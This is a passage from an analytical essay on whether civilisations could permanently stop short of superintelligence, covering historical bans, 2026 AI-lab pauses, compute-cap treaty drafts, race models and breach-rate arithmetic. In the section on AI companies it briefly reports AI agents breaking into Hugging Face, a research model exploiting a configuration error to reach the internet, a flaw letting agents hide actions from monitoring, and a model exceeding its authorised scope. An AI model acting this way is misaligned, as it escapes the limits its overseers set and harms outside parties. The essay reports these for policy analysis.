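The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans their development, production and stockpiling, took effect in 1975. The Americans had less to lose because they already had nuclear weapons, and they worried that poorer countries could copy cheap biological ones. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation with tens of thousands of employees that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise.

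In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a biological weapons programme but had little idea of its scale until one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. The convention still has no system of inspections.

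Biologists learned to join DNA from different species in the early 1970s. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to stop certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, until the dangers were clearer. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work behind safety barriers matched to the risk, and to continue to hold off on the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules in 1976 and substantially relaxed them from 1979, as evidence grew that the dangers were smaller than feared. American regulators approved insulin from engineered bacteria in 1982.

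Researchers did not always keep to even these limits. In 1977 a team in San Francisco, racing to copy the insulin gene, used a ring of bacterial DNA before the National Institutes of Health had certified it as safe. The team later said it had destroyed the material. The Asilomar pause succeeded, but its organisers never meant it to be permanent.

Human reproductive cloning is the strongest of these cases. In 1997, Scottish researchers announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries have since banned cloning people. A Chinese team reported cloned monkeys in 2018, so cloning a person is probably feasible, but in the almost 30 years since Dolly, nobody has credibly claimed to have done it. However, the temptation is modest, because a clone takes as long to raise as any other child and most infertile couples have other options.

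The limit on germline editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit, failed much sooner. The CRISPR technique made gene editing cheap and fairly precise from 2012. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos for pregnancies until researchers had resolved questions of safety and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. He published videos about the twins after a journalist, not an inspector, found documents about the trial online. A third child followed, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

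Restraint came too late to stop the first nuclear weapons from being built in 1945, but it slowed their spread. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Maas counts some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

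The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, provides for inspections, and American protection gave several allies less reason to build their own nuclear weapons. But India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Cheaper technology contributed to this spread. Pakistan enriched uranium with centrifuges based on designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. The centrifuges were much easier to hide than the huge enrichment plants of the 1940s. Khan's network later supplied North Korea, Iran and Libya.

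| Technology | Who held back | How long | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms in Japan | The shogunate, through controls on gunmaking and ownership | About 250 years | Many guns remained; foreign pressure ended the isolation in 1853 |
| Biological weapons | Members of the 1975 convention | 51 years so far | The Soviet Union secretly broke it on a large scale |
| Risky recombinant DNA experiments | Biologists, then government funders | Seven months for the pause; several years for strict rules | Minor breaches; relaxed as the dangers came to look smaller |
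| Human reproductive cloning | National governments and most scientists | Almost 30 years so far | No confirmed breach |
| Human germline editing | National governments and most scientists | About six years after CRISPR | He Jiankui broke it in 2018; most scientists still hold back |
| Nuclear weapons | Most governments, under a treaty since 1970 | 56 years so far under the treaty | Spread slowed; nine countries have them |

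If restraint had become pointless as soon as anyone went ahead with a technology, only holding back human cloning would clearly count as a success. The Asilomar pause achieved its purpose, but biologists later did many of the experiments it had delayed.

### Grace's wider list

Grand treaties are only a small part of the record. Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, argues that people hold back from valuable technologies all the time. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists fields in which she guesses that concerns about safety or ethics have made research or use much slower than it could be:

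- Medical research. US regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year.
- Nuclear energy.
- Fracking.
- Genetically modified food, gene drives and early recombinant DNA research.
- Nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons.
- Human cloning and genetic modification.
- New recreational drugs.
- Geoengineering.
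- Research on human subjects, because of rules on ethics and data.
- Subjects that scientists find distasteful or embarrassing, such as some research into intelligence.

Most of these technologies were only slowed, and some only in certain places. AI Impacts adds "in some countries" to its entries for fracking and genetically modified organisms. When one country rejects a technology and its neighbour uses it, the technology is still available to the species. Germany, for example, closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, while France kept dozens running.

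Geoengineering is one of the more impressive examples of restraint. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere could stop or reverse global warming for $1–10 billion a year. A single large country would gain at least tens of billions a year, so it could profit from acting alone. None has done so, mainly because nobody has done enough research to know that the risks are small, and opposition from most climate scientists has made that research hard to fund. The temptation will probably grow as the planet warms.

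To support limits on AI, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2024) gives a shorter list in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* of technologies that humanity chose not to develop or stopped advancing: human cloning, germline engineering, eugenics and advanced biological weapons. Eugenics is a poor example, because American states forcibly sterilised more than 60,000 people before the practice fell out of favour. Biological weapons are almost as weak an example, because the Soviet Union had a programme to develop them.

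Grace also thinks the economic pressure to develop new technology is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans a year. Penicillin shows that people don't always develop profitable inventions quickly, but an 11-year delay is very short compared with the lifetime of a civilisation.

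Her best argument concerns technologies that would harm their makers. If a superintelligence would destroy whoever built it, people would have no more economic reason to build one than to build a machine nobody wants. They would do so only by mistake, or because they cared more about immediate rewards than later harm. On this view, a species that understood the danger well might find restraint fairly easy. But its members may disagree about the danger, and the most optimistic are the most likely to build the machine.

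### AI companies in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This policy is close to an application of Vinge's argument.

In July, employees of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter with 1,171 signatories. The letter says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research everywhere, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

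OpenAI then paused training twice. In August it announced a two-week halt to part of its training, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October.

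During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

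In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. By 26 November OpenAI had released newer versions of its models, which Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, calls Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. The company gave up one release but continued the series.

The US government did not impose a slowdown. On 29 September President Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. Two months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still asking for a federal law. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call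 for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes his view that only a law could ensure widespread compliance.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour fits human values and intentions. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, as METR estimated, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a delay of about 11 weeks would have at the old pace.

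Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, though, which made up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News. The company also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security work. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) counted such transfers as a further sacrifice.

Outsiders have to trust Anthropic about the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the actual one, and that Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. The newsletter accepts that Anthropic moved the date, because the company mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares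 began trading. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

These delays are different from a lasting decision to hold back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants to slow down enough to proceed safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence, which pushes others to race too.

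OpenAI has gone a little further in its public statements. *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and these limits could be raised over time. The company says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, but it also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. It says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, which is some evidence of restraint under temptation, although the pause lasted only 11 days.

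Rivals are less certain to overtake a company or country that slows down than Amodei's argument suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are about six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from the American laboratories. Followers that depend on the leader slow down somewhat when the leader does. The article concludes that limits on American computing power or research methods would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. This weakens Vinge's argument over the short term, although a follower can still overtake a leader that stops completely, but it would take longer.

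Maas argues that AI is harder to hold back than many earlier technologies. The technologies that one country or organisation abandoned often needed long development with an uncertain payoff, and had no profitable uses along the way. Some belonged to a single institution, and others were unpopular. In contrast, several companies are competing to develop AI, and they can sell each new model. But these obstacles to restraint are partly features of human economies. A species whose only computers belonged to one public institution might find it easier to stop developing AI.

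### Why decades say little about millennia

Most countries left human cloning alone, and nobody is known to have exploited their restraint, so Vinge's claim that banning a technology merely lets someone else get it is too strong as a general rule. But restraint has usually been partial, and it has tended to weaken when a foreign power arrived, as in Japan, or when the technology became cheaper, as with centrifuges and gene editing.

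None of these limits has lasted nearly long enough to show whether a civilisation could stay below the threshold permanently. Japan's lasted 250 years, and a million years is 4,000 times as long. A limit with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year would more likely than not last 50 years, but would almost certainly fail within 1,000. If it had held for 50 years, we could not tell it apart from one that was a hundred times safer.

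The chance of failure is also unlikely to stay constant. Equipment gets cheaper, knowledge spreads, and later generations forget why the rule was made. A civilisation might improve its inspections quickly enough to keep up, but no human institution has tried to police one technology through a thousand years of scientific progress.

Breaches that nobody detects make restraint look more successful than it is. In 1988 a historian who counted only confirmed breaches would have wrongly credited the Soviet Union with 13 years of compliance with the biological weapons treaty. Even the clean record on human cloning is uncertain, because a healthy clone would look like any other child.

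Maas describes a bias in the other direction. People remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but tend to forget technologies that nobody built, so restraint may be more common than it seems. This doesn't cancel out the bias from hidden breaches, which leads us to overestimate how often people who hold back continue to do so. That second error matters more for a civilisation that has already decided to stop short of superintelligence.

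The historical record also has an observation selection effect, because it contains only breaches that humanity survived. The Soviet programme stayed secret for years without ending civilisation, and inspectors could still respond once they knew about it. If a secret project built a superintelligence, others might discover it too late to restore the limit.

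## Models and proposals for stopping short of superintelligence

No human ban has had to hold for thousands of years, so anyone asking whether restraint could last that long has to rely on models. Some models describe civilisations that change course before a crisis. Others describe rival developers who might all prefer to stop but don't trust each other. A few writers have drafted rules that would keep AI below a stated limit.

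### Civilisations that give up fast growth

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The 'Sustainability Solution' to the Fermi Paradox*, suggested that exponential growth may be unsustainable for every intelligent species. Civilisations that kept growing fast would exhaust their resources and collapse, leaving those that grew slowly. Likavčan (2025), in *The Grass of the Universe*, explains that they were challenging the hidden assumption that aliens would fill the galaxy. People who expect this are generalising from one species, and even among humans many societies never expanded.

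Energy use can't grow exponentially for long. If humanity's use of 20 trillion watts grew by 1 per cent a year, it would match the Sun's total output after about 3,100 years and the output of every star in the Milky Way after about 5,500. Light takes roughly 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so no civilisation could reach all those stars in time.

These limits apply to energy and materials, but a civilisation can still find better algorithms without using more energy. Haqq-Misra and Baum think slow-growing civilisations may be capable of radio broadcasts and interstellar exploration. The civilisations that survive in their account could have built superintelligence while using resources sustainably.

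Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, proposed a mechanism for the collapse and a way to escape it. They start from a 2007 study of cities by the complexity theorist Luis Bettencourt and colleagues, who found that wages, patents, crime and several other totals rise as N^β, where N is the city's population and β is about 1.2. A city twice as large therefore produces about 2.3 times as much, or 15 per cent more per person, probably because its inhabitants have more contact with each other. From this Bettencourt and colleagues derived a growth equation:

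dN/dt = (Y/E)·N^β − (R/E)·N

Here Y·N^β is the city's supply of resources, R is the amount needed to maintain one person, and E is the amount needed to add another. With β above 1, the supply eventually outgrows what maintenance requires and the modelled population becomes infinite at a finite date, much as in the earlier growth equation with e = β − 1. A real city would run out of energy first. A major innovation can change the constants and postpone this crisis, but the time until the next crisis is roughly proportional to 1/N^(β−1). With β at 1.2, that interval halves each time the population becomes 32 times larger.

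Wong and Bartlett apply this to a whole planet connected by the internet. "Asymptotic burnout" comes when crises arrive faster than the civilisation can innovate. To avoid it, the civilisation has to recognise where it is heading and choose stability over growth. They call this choice "homeostatic awakening", after homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps its internal conditions steady. It must come early enough to leave time for reorganising society. The evidence for the steps in this argument varies a good deal:

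| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Social output rises faster than a city's population | Measurements of many cities, with β at about 1.2 |
| Growth leads to repeated crises | Follows from the equation, if the equation describes how cities grow |
| The internet makes the world behave like one city | A conjecture; the movement of people out of city centres during the Covid-19 pandemic is anecdotal support |
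| Other species form similar societies | A conjecture; Wong and Bartlett accept that cities may be a quirk of life on Earth |
| Crises eventually outpace innovation | Partial analogies, such as the abandonment of Angkor and Babylon |
| A civilisation can choose stability | Partial precedents: the ban on chemicals that destroy ozone, the whaling moratorium, and a fall in nuclear warheads from over 70,000 to under 14,000 |

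Wong and Bartlett say there is no evidence yet for their hypothesis. World population growth has slowed since the 1960s while communication has become far easier, which counts against the growth equation. They mention Bhutan, which pursues "Gross National Happiness" instead of maximising economic output, but concede that it may be an isolated case. None of their precedents involved giving up growth in general.

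They add that if β is between 1 and 2, a civilisation could in theory survive for ever by meeting every crisis with an innovation, because the intervals between crises add up to an infinite time. This is true if the population rises by the same number of people in each cycle. If it doubles in each cycle, infinitely many crises fit into less than eight times the first interval, even when β is 1.2.

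Reason's *Alien Civilizations Either Self-Destruct or Transcend to 'Homeostatic Awakening,' Argues New Study* dismisses the analysis as "a gussied-up Malthusian parable". Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow its food supply, but better farming and falling birth rates later prevented this in industrial countries. The article doesn't develop the criticism. It is only half fair, because Wong and Bartlett allow for innovation, though their equation doesn't account for families choosing to have fewer children.

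Their singularity is a crisis of population and energy demand, not the arrival of superintelligence. AI matters in their model mainly because it might raise β, perhaps above 2, if machines come to interact with each other more than people do. A civilisation could awaken in their sense and later build a superintelligence that ran on very little power, or it could ban superintelligence and still exhaust its planet.

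Their idea of a window between recognising a danger and reaching it does apply to superintelligence. Humans have known about the possibility since at least Good's 1965 paper, so the window has lasted more than 60 years. But Good concluded that people should build the machine soon, so recognising the threshold evidently doesn't always persuade people to stop before it.

### Aguirre's line

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes that developers not build any system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, a limit they could recognise before crossing it. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program, outperforms experts but only at predicting the shapes of proteins. Aguirre classes GPT-4 as general but weak in autonomy and intelligence. He calls AI that stays within the limit "Tool AI" and thinks it could provide almost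 everything people want from the technology.

Aguirre admits that improving one of the three properties tends to improve the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 arguably had a good deal of all three. Aguirre would therefore make developers strictly liable (liable even if not at fault) for harm from systems that combine them. Developers could avoid this liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable.

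He backs this line with limits on computation, which is easier to measure than autonomy. No AI system could use more than 10^27 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) in total, which was more than any developer had used by early 2025, or run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. If developers distilled a smaller model from a larger one, the smaller model's total would include the computation used for the larger one, so they couldn't evade the limit by releasing only the smaller model.

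Takahashi estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 calculations per second. At that rate, Aguirre's speed limit equals about 10,000 brains, and the limit on total computation is about 160 times the 6 × 10^24 calculations a brain performs in its first 20 years. The comparison is rough, because evolution had shaped much of the brain before those 20 years began. But it gives little assurance that a system within Aguirre's limits would fall short of superintelligence.

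Verification would rely on the chips. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of them, so inspectors would have few places to watch. Each chip could sign its messages with a secret cryptographic key. If a signed reply reached an inspector's station within a thousandth of a second of the station's query, the chip would have to be within 150 kilometres, because nothing travels faster than light. The hardware could also block connections to unapproved chips, or stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its permission.

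Under Aguirre's proposal, the United States would first ask companies to halt any training above the limit and require them to register runs above 10^25 FLOP. It would then negotiate an agreement with China and other countries that can make advanced chips. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would receive reports directly from the hardware and could lower the limit as algorithms improved.

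### A draft treaty

Proposals for such an agreement are older than Aguirre's essay. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft that borrows principles from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team wrote a more detailed draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

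Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would apply to new models trained with that much computation. Any site with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be monitored.

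Scher and colleagues think a partial agreement would not last. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Under their proposal, the two countries would therefore lead a coalition that would use export controls and sanctions against those outside it and, if necessary, act to disrupt their projects.

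The draft agreement would let existing AI systems keep running. This makes it more acceptable, but a government that broke the agreement could quickly use the remaining chips for a forbidden project. If the coalition instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. A civilisation that stops further from the threshold therefore has more time to respond to a breach, but gives up more useful technology.

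Scher and colleagues want a halt before AI can automate much of AI research, because after that inspectors would have to control how existing models are used, as well as the training of new ones. Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude already leads suggests that little time remains in which an agreement controlling only training would be enough.

Both proposals leave open the possibility of building superintelligence later. Scher and colleagues want a halt that might last for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. Aguirre would let later generations decide whether to go further. A civilisation that wanted to stay below the threshold permanently would need rules that kept working as the rest of its technology improved.

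### Why a fixed limit wears away

A limit on computation limits capability only indirectly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the same capability would need only 1/243 of the computation after five years. A civilisation that fixed its computation limit just short of what superintelligence requires would probably not stay short of it for long.

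Anyone could keep 16 chips without inspection, and the danger from these would grow quickly. Running at half their top speed, they would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations. After five years of threefold annual improvement, they could match the result of that run in about six days. After a little over four years, a run too small to need approval could match one at the threshold of the original ban.

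A stricter limit gains little time, since the thousandfold difference between Aguirre's limit and the one in the treaty draft is worth only 6.3 years of algorithmic progress at that rate. Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. Aguirre reports that the cost of a given performance has fallen by about 30 per cent a year. If that fall reflects hardware alone, it and algorithmic progress together would let a dollar buy about 1,400 times as much effective computation after five years.

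Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on better algorithms too. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and check that approved training runs used only known methods. If the restrictions slowed algorithmic progress from threefold a year to 10 per cent a year, effective computation would take about 58 years to grow 243-fold. Only ending progress entirely would stop the erosion. A single discovery could also undo years of restraint. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

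The coalition could keep lowering the limit instead. Eventually the limit would cover home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt governments could or should monitor. Algorithms can't improve for ever, so the erosion would end if superintelligence turned out to need more computation than small groups could obtain. Nobody knows the minimum, but the human brain uses little power, which suggests that it may be low.

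### Rivals who would rather stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Hassabis said he thought he would. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity between teams ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

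Suppose there are n teams and none knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by about d/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × enmity. But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and then the cut has only added d to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

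s = μ/(enmity × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ at 1, the model gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing about capabilities | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely, although extra teams can reduce the danger in some cases where capability matters much more than risk-taking. Knowledge of capabilities also increases the risk. For example, a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take chances.

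The model has no option to stop, however. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), adds one. Two firms advance the technology until they choose to stop for good. Further development risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, but they can safely go on using what they have already built. Once one firm has stopped, the other continues only while further development would raise its profits by a larger percentage each year than the annual risk of disaster. For example, it would continue if the gain were 5 per cent and the risk 3 per cent.

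If each firm can see at once when the other stops, both stop by the point where this comparison favours stopping. Either can stop first, knowing that the other will see it and follow. If they find out too slowly, a firm that stops may gain nothing, because its rival keeps going. Racing until disaster can then be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its own plan. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

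At moderate levels of trust, faster detection by inspectors can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first, so that both stopping immediately is no longer an equilibrium. Even faster detection makes it an equilibrium again. This is consistent with the earlier race model, in which information about rivals' abilities was harmful, because inspectors could report whether a laboratory had stopped without revealing how good its researchers were.

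Even with perfect inspection, the firms stop only where stopping is in their own interest. If profits always grow faster than the risk, the firms never stop. They also count only their own losses, so they may accept a risk that everyone else would refuse.

Other models differ on how much fear of disaster restrains a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), rivals keep racing however large the catastrophe would be, because holding back saves nobody if a rival will go ahead anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the idea that countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. Racing raises a country's own risks and makes its opponents more likely to race, so it may not be in the country's interest. If that is right, persuasion could achieve much of what a treaty would have to enforce, at least while leaders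 agreed about the danger.

### The case for a singleton, and its dangers

A developer with no possible rivals has no need to race. Bostrom calls a single decision-making power at the highest level, able to prevent any rival from arising, a "singleton". Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* traces the term to an article Bostrom published in 2005. A singleton could be a world government, a dictator, a machine or a group of powers that always act together. The coalition in the treaty draft would come close to being a singleton in one field, since it would enforce its rules on countries that had never signed.

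Lasting restraint may need something like a singleton, because otherwise every independent power would have to keep its word indefinitely. A singleton would also have to know about every group able to build superintelligence, and the number of such groups would grow as algorithms improved. Settling planets around other stars would make its task harder, since a breach on any of them could endanger the rest and the singleton's orders might take decades to arrive.

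The greatest danger is that a singleton might govern badly and nobody could replace it. People have fled tyrannies for other countries, and foreign powers have sometimes overthrown tyrants. Neither could happen under a singleton. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, but they argue that superintelligence would concentrate power much more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. This is a fair defence of a halt lasting decades, but a permanent halt would require the surveillance to be permanent too.

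A Palladium article argues that no stable singleton is possible, because any government or mind has internal factions that have little reason to cooperate without an outside enemy. A singleton's values also change as the world changes, partly because of its own success. The article adds that mathematical limits on what a system can prove about itself suggest that this instability is fundamental.

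Those limits show that certain kinds of proof are impossible, not that every government must fall apart. Palladium's argument also concerns a singleton that imposes a whole system of values forever, whereas factions could maintain a ban while disagreeing about everything else. But over a million years the ban would have to survive many changes of government, and a faction losing a power struggle would have a strong motive to break it.

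A superintelligence might be better at keeping rivals from arising. According to Palladium, Yudkowsky originally proposed building a friendly superintelligence that would essentially take over the world, primarily to stop anyone else's unfriendly AI. That might prevent a second superintelligence, but the civilisation would already have built the first.

### The arithmetic of breach

The breach rate is the yearly probability that someone crosses the threshold in spite of the restraint. If it stays at p, the share of restrained civilisations that still hold after t years is

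(1 − p)^t

If halts short of superintelligence each have a 0.1 per cent chance of failing every year, about 37 per cent will still hold after 1,000 years. For a halt to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its annual chance of failing must be about 7 in 10 million.

| Yearly breach rate | Half have failed after | Still holding after 1,000 years | Still holding after 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
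| 0.1% | About 700 years | 37% | Effectively none |
| 0.01% | About 7,000 years | 90% | Effectively none |
| 1 in a million | About 700,000 years | 99.9% | 37% |
| 7 in 10 million | About 1 million years | 99.9% | 50% |

Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, showed how such a rate can arise from many small risks. Sotos, a physician, was concerned with engineered diseases, not AI. He assumed that a certain number of people or groups could each end civilisation, and that each had the same small chance of doing so in any year, whether on purpose or by accident. The median survival time is then about

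0.7/(number of actors × yearly chance for each)

If a million actors each have a one-in-a-billion chance per year of ending their civilisation, the combined risk is 0.1 per cent a year and the median survival time is about 700 years. After 56,000 years, only one civilisation in 10^24 would remain. To estimate how many actors there might be, Sotos counted scientists who publish on genetic techniques. He found over 1.5 million names in eight years of publications, about 180,000 of them on five or more articles. For nuclear weapons, he put the number of actors at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia.

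The spread of knowledge shortens these times. If the number of actors grows by 2 per cent a year, the median falls from 700 years to about 135. Sotos treats such growth only as a short-term model, because there would eventually be more actors than people.

For superintelligence, the number of actors may be much smaller at first, since the work currently needs large data centres. But far more people might want to build a superintelligence than to start a plague, because they expect it to make them rich or cure diseases. If 100 organisations were able to build one, an even chance that none would do so for a million years would require a yearly chance of about 7 in a billion for each. That would be very hard to achieve when the organisations had both the means and a motive.

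The yearly chance that restraint fails could differ between civilisations, and those with the lowest chance would eventually make up most of those still restrained. Suppose the chance was 0.1 per cent a year for 99 per cent of restrained civilisations and one in a billion a year for the rest. After a million years, about 1 per cent of the original number would still be restrained, nearly all of them from the safer group.

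Breach rates could also fall over time. Inspectors might get better at finding secret projects, and people who grew up with the ban might feel little temptation to break it. Sotos doubts that the rates in his model would stay constant in a real civilisation, and says that better defences could markedly reduce the number of actors able to do harm. If the breach rate began at 0.1 per cent and halved every 500 years, about 49 per cent of civilisations would never have a breach, however long they lasted.

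But the rate has to fall fast enough. Suppose it began at 0.1 per cent and fell to half that after 1,000 years, a third after 2,000, a quarter after 3,000 and so on. Half of the civilisations would still hold after 1,000 years but only about one in 1,000 after a million, and the share would keep falling towards zero.

Sotos gives reasons to doubt that defences could ever eliminate the danger. Each new form of attack may need its own defence, so if a million attacks were possible and each took a year to counter, a civilisation would remain at risk for a million years. Similarly, a new algorithm or kind of chip could open a route to superintelligence that inspectors had not learned to detect. Institutions also learn largely from their failures, but the first failure of this ban might leave no chance to learn from it.

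Whether restraint can be permanent therefore depends on how far the breach rate can fall. If it can keep falling fast enough, some civilisations will never cross the threshold, and those that go on developing in other fields will be counterexamples to the conditional universality claim. If it can't fall below one in a million a year, fewer than one in 20,000 restrained civilisations will still be below the threshold after ten million years.

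## Ethical models and surveys on whether to make the transition

A civilisation able to stay below the threshold would still have to decide whether to do so. Restraint avoids the dangers of superintelligence but gives up the benefits of a safe one, such as cures for diseases. How these dangers and benefits compare depends on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, a choice matters only through its effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On an impersonal view, people who might exist in the distant future also count, even if our choice determines whether they ever exist.

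### Superintelligence as risky surgery

In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, whereas some opponents compare it to Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation the disease will probably be fatal within months. He argues that going without superintelligence is also unsafe, because about 170,000 people die every day and most people now alive will die within decades.

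The paper takes the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work. Its simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everybody at once, it raises life expectancy when

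(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. This break-even risk depends heavily on how much life superintelligence adds. If people could expect 60 years instead of 1,400, it would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if those years were also twice as good.

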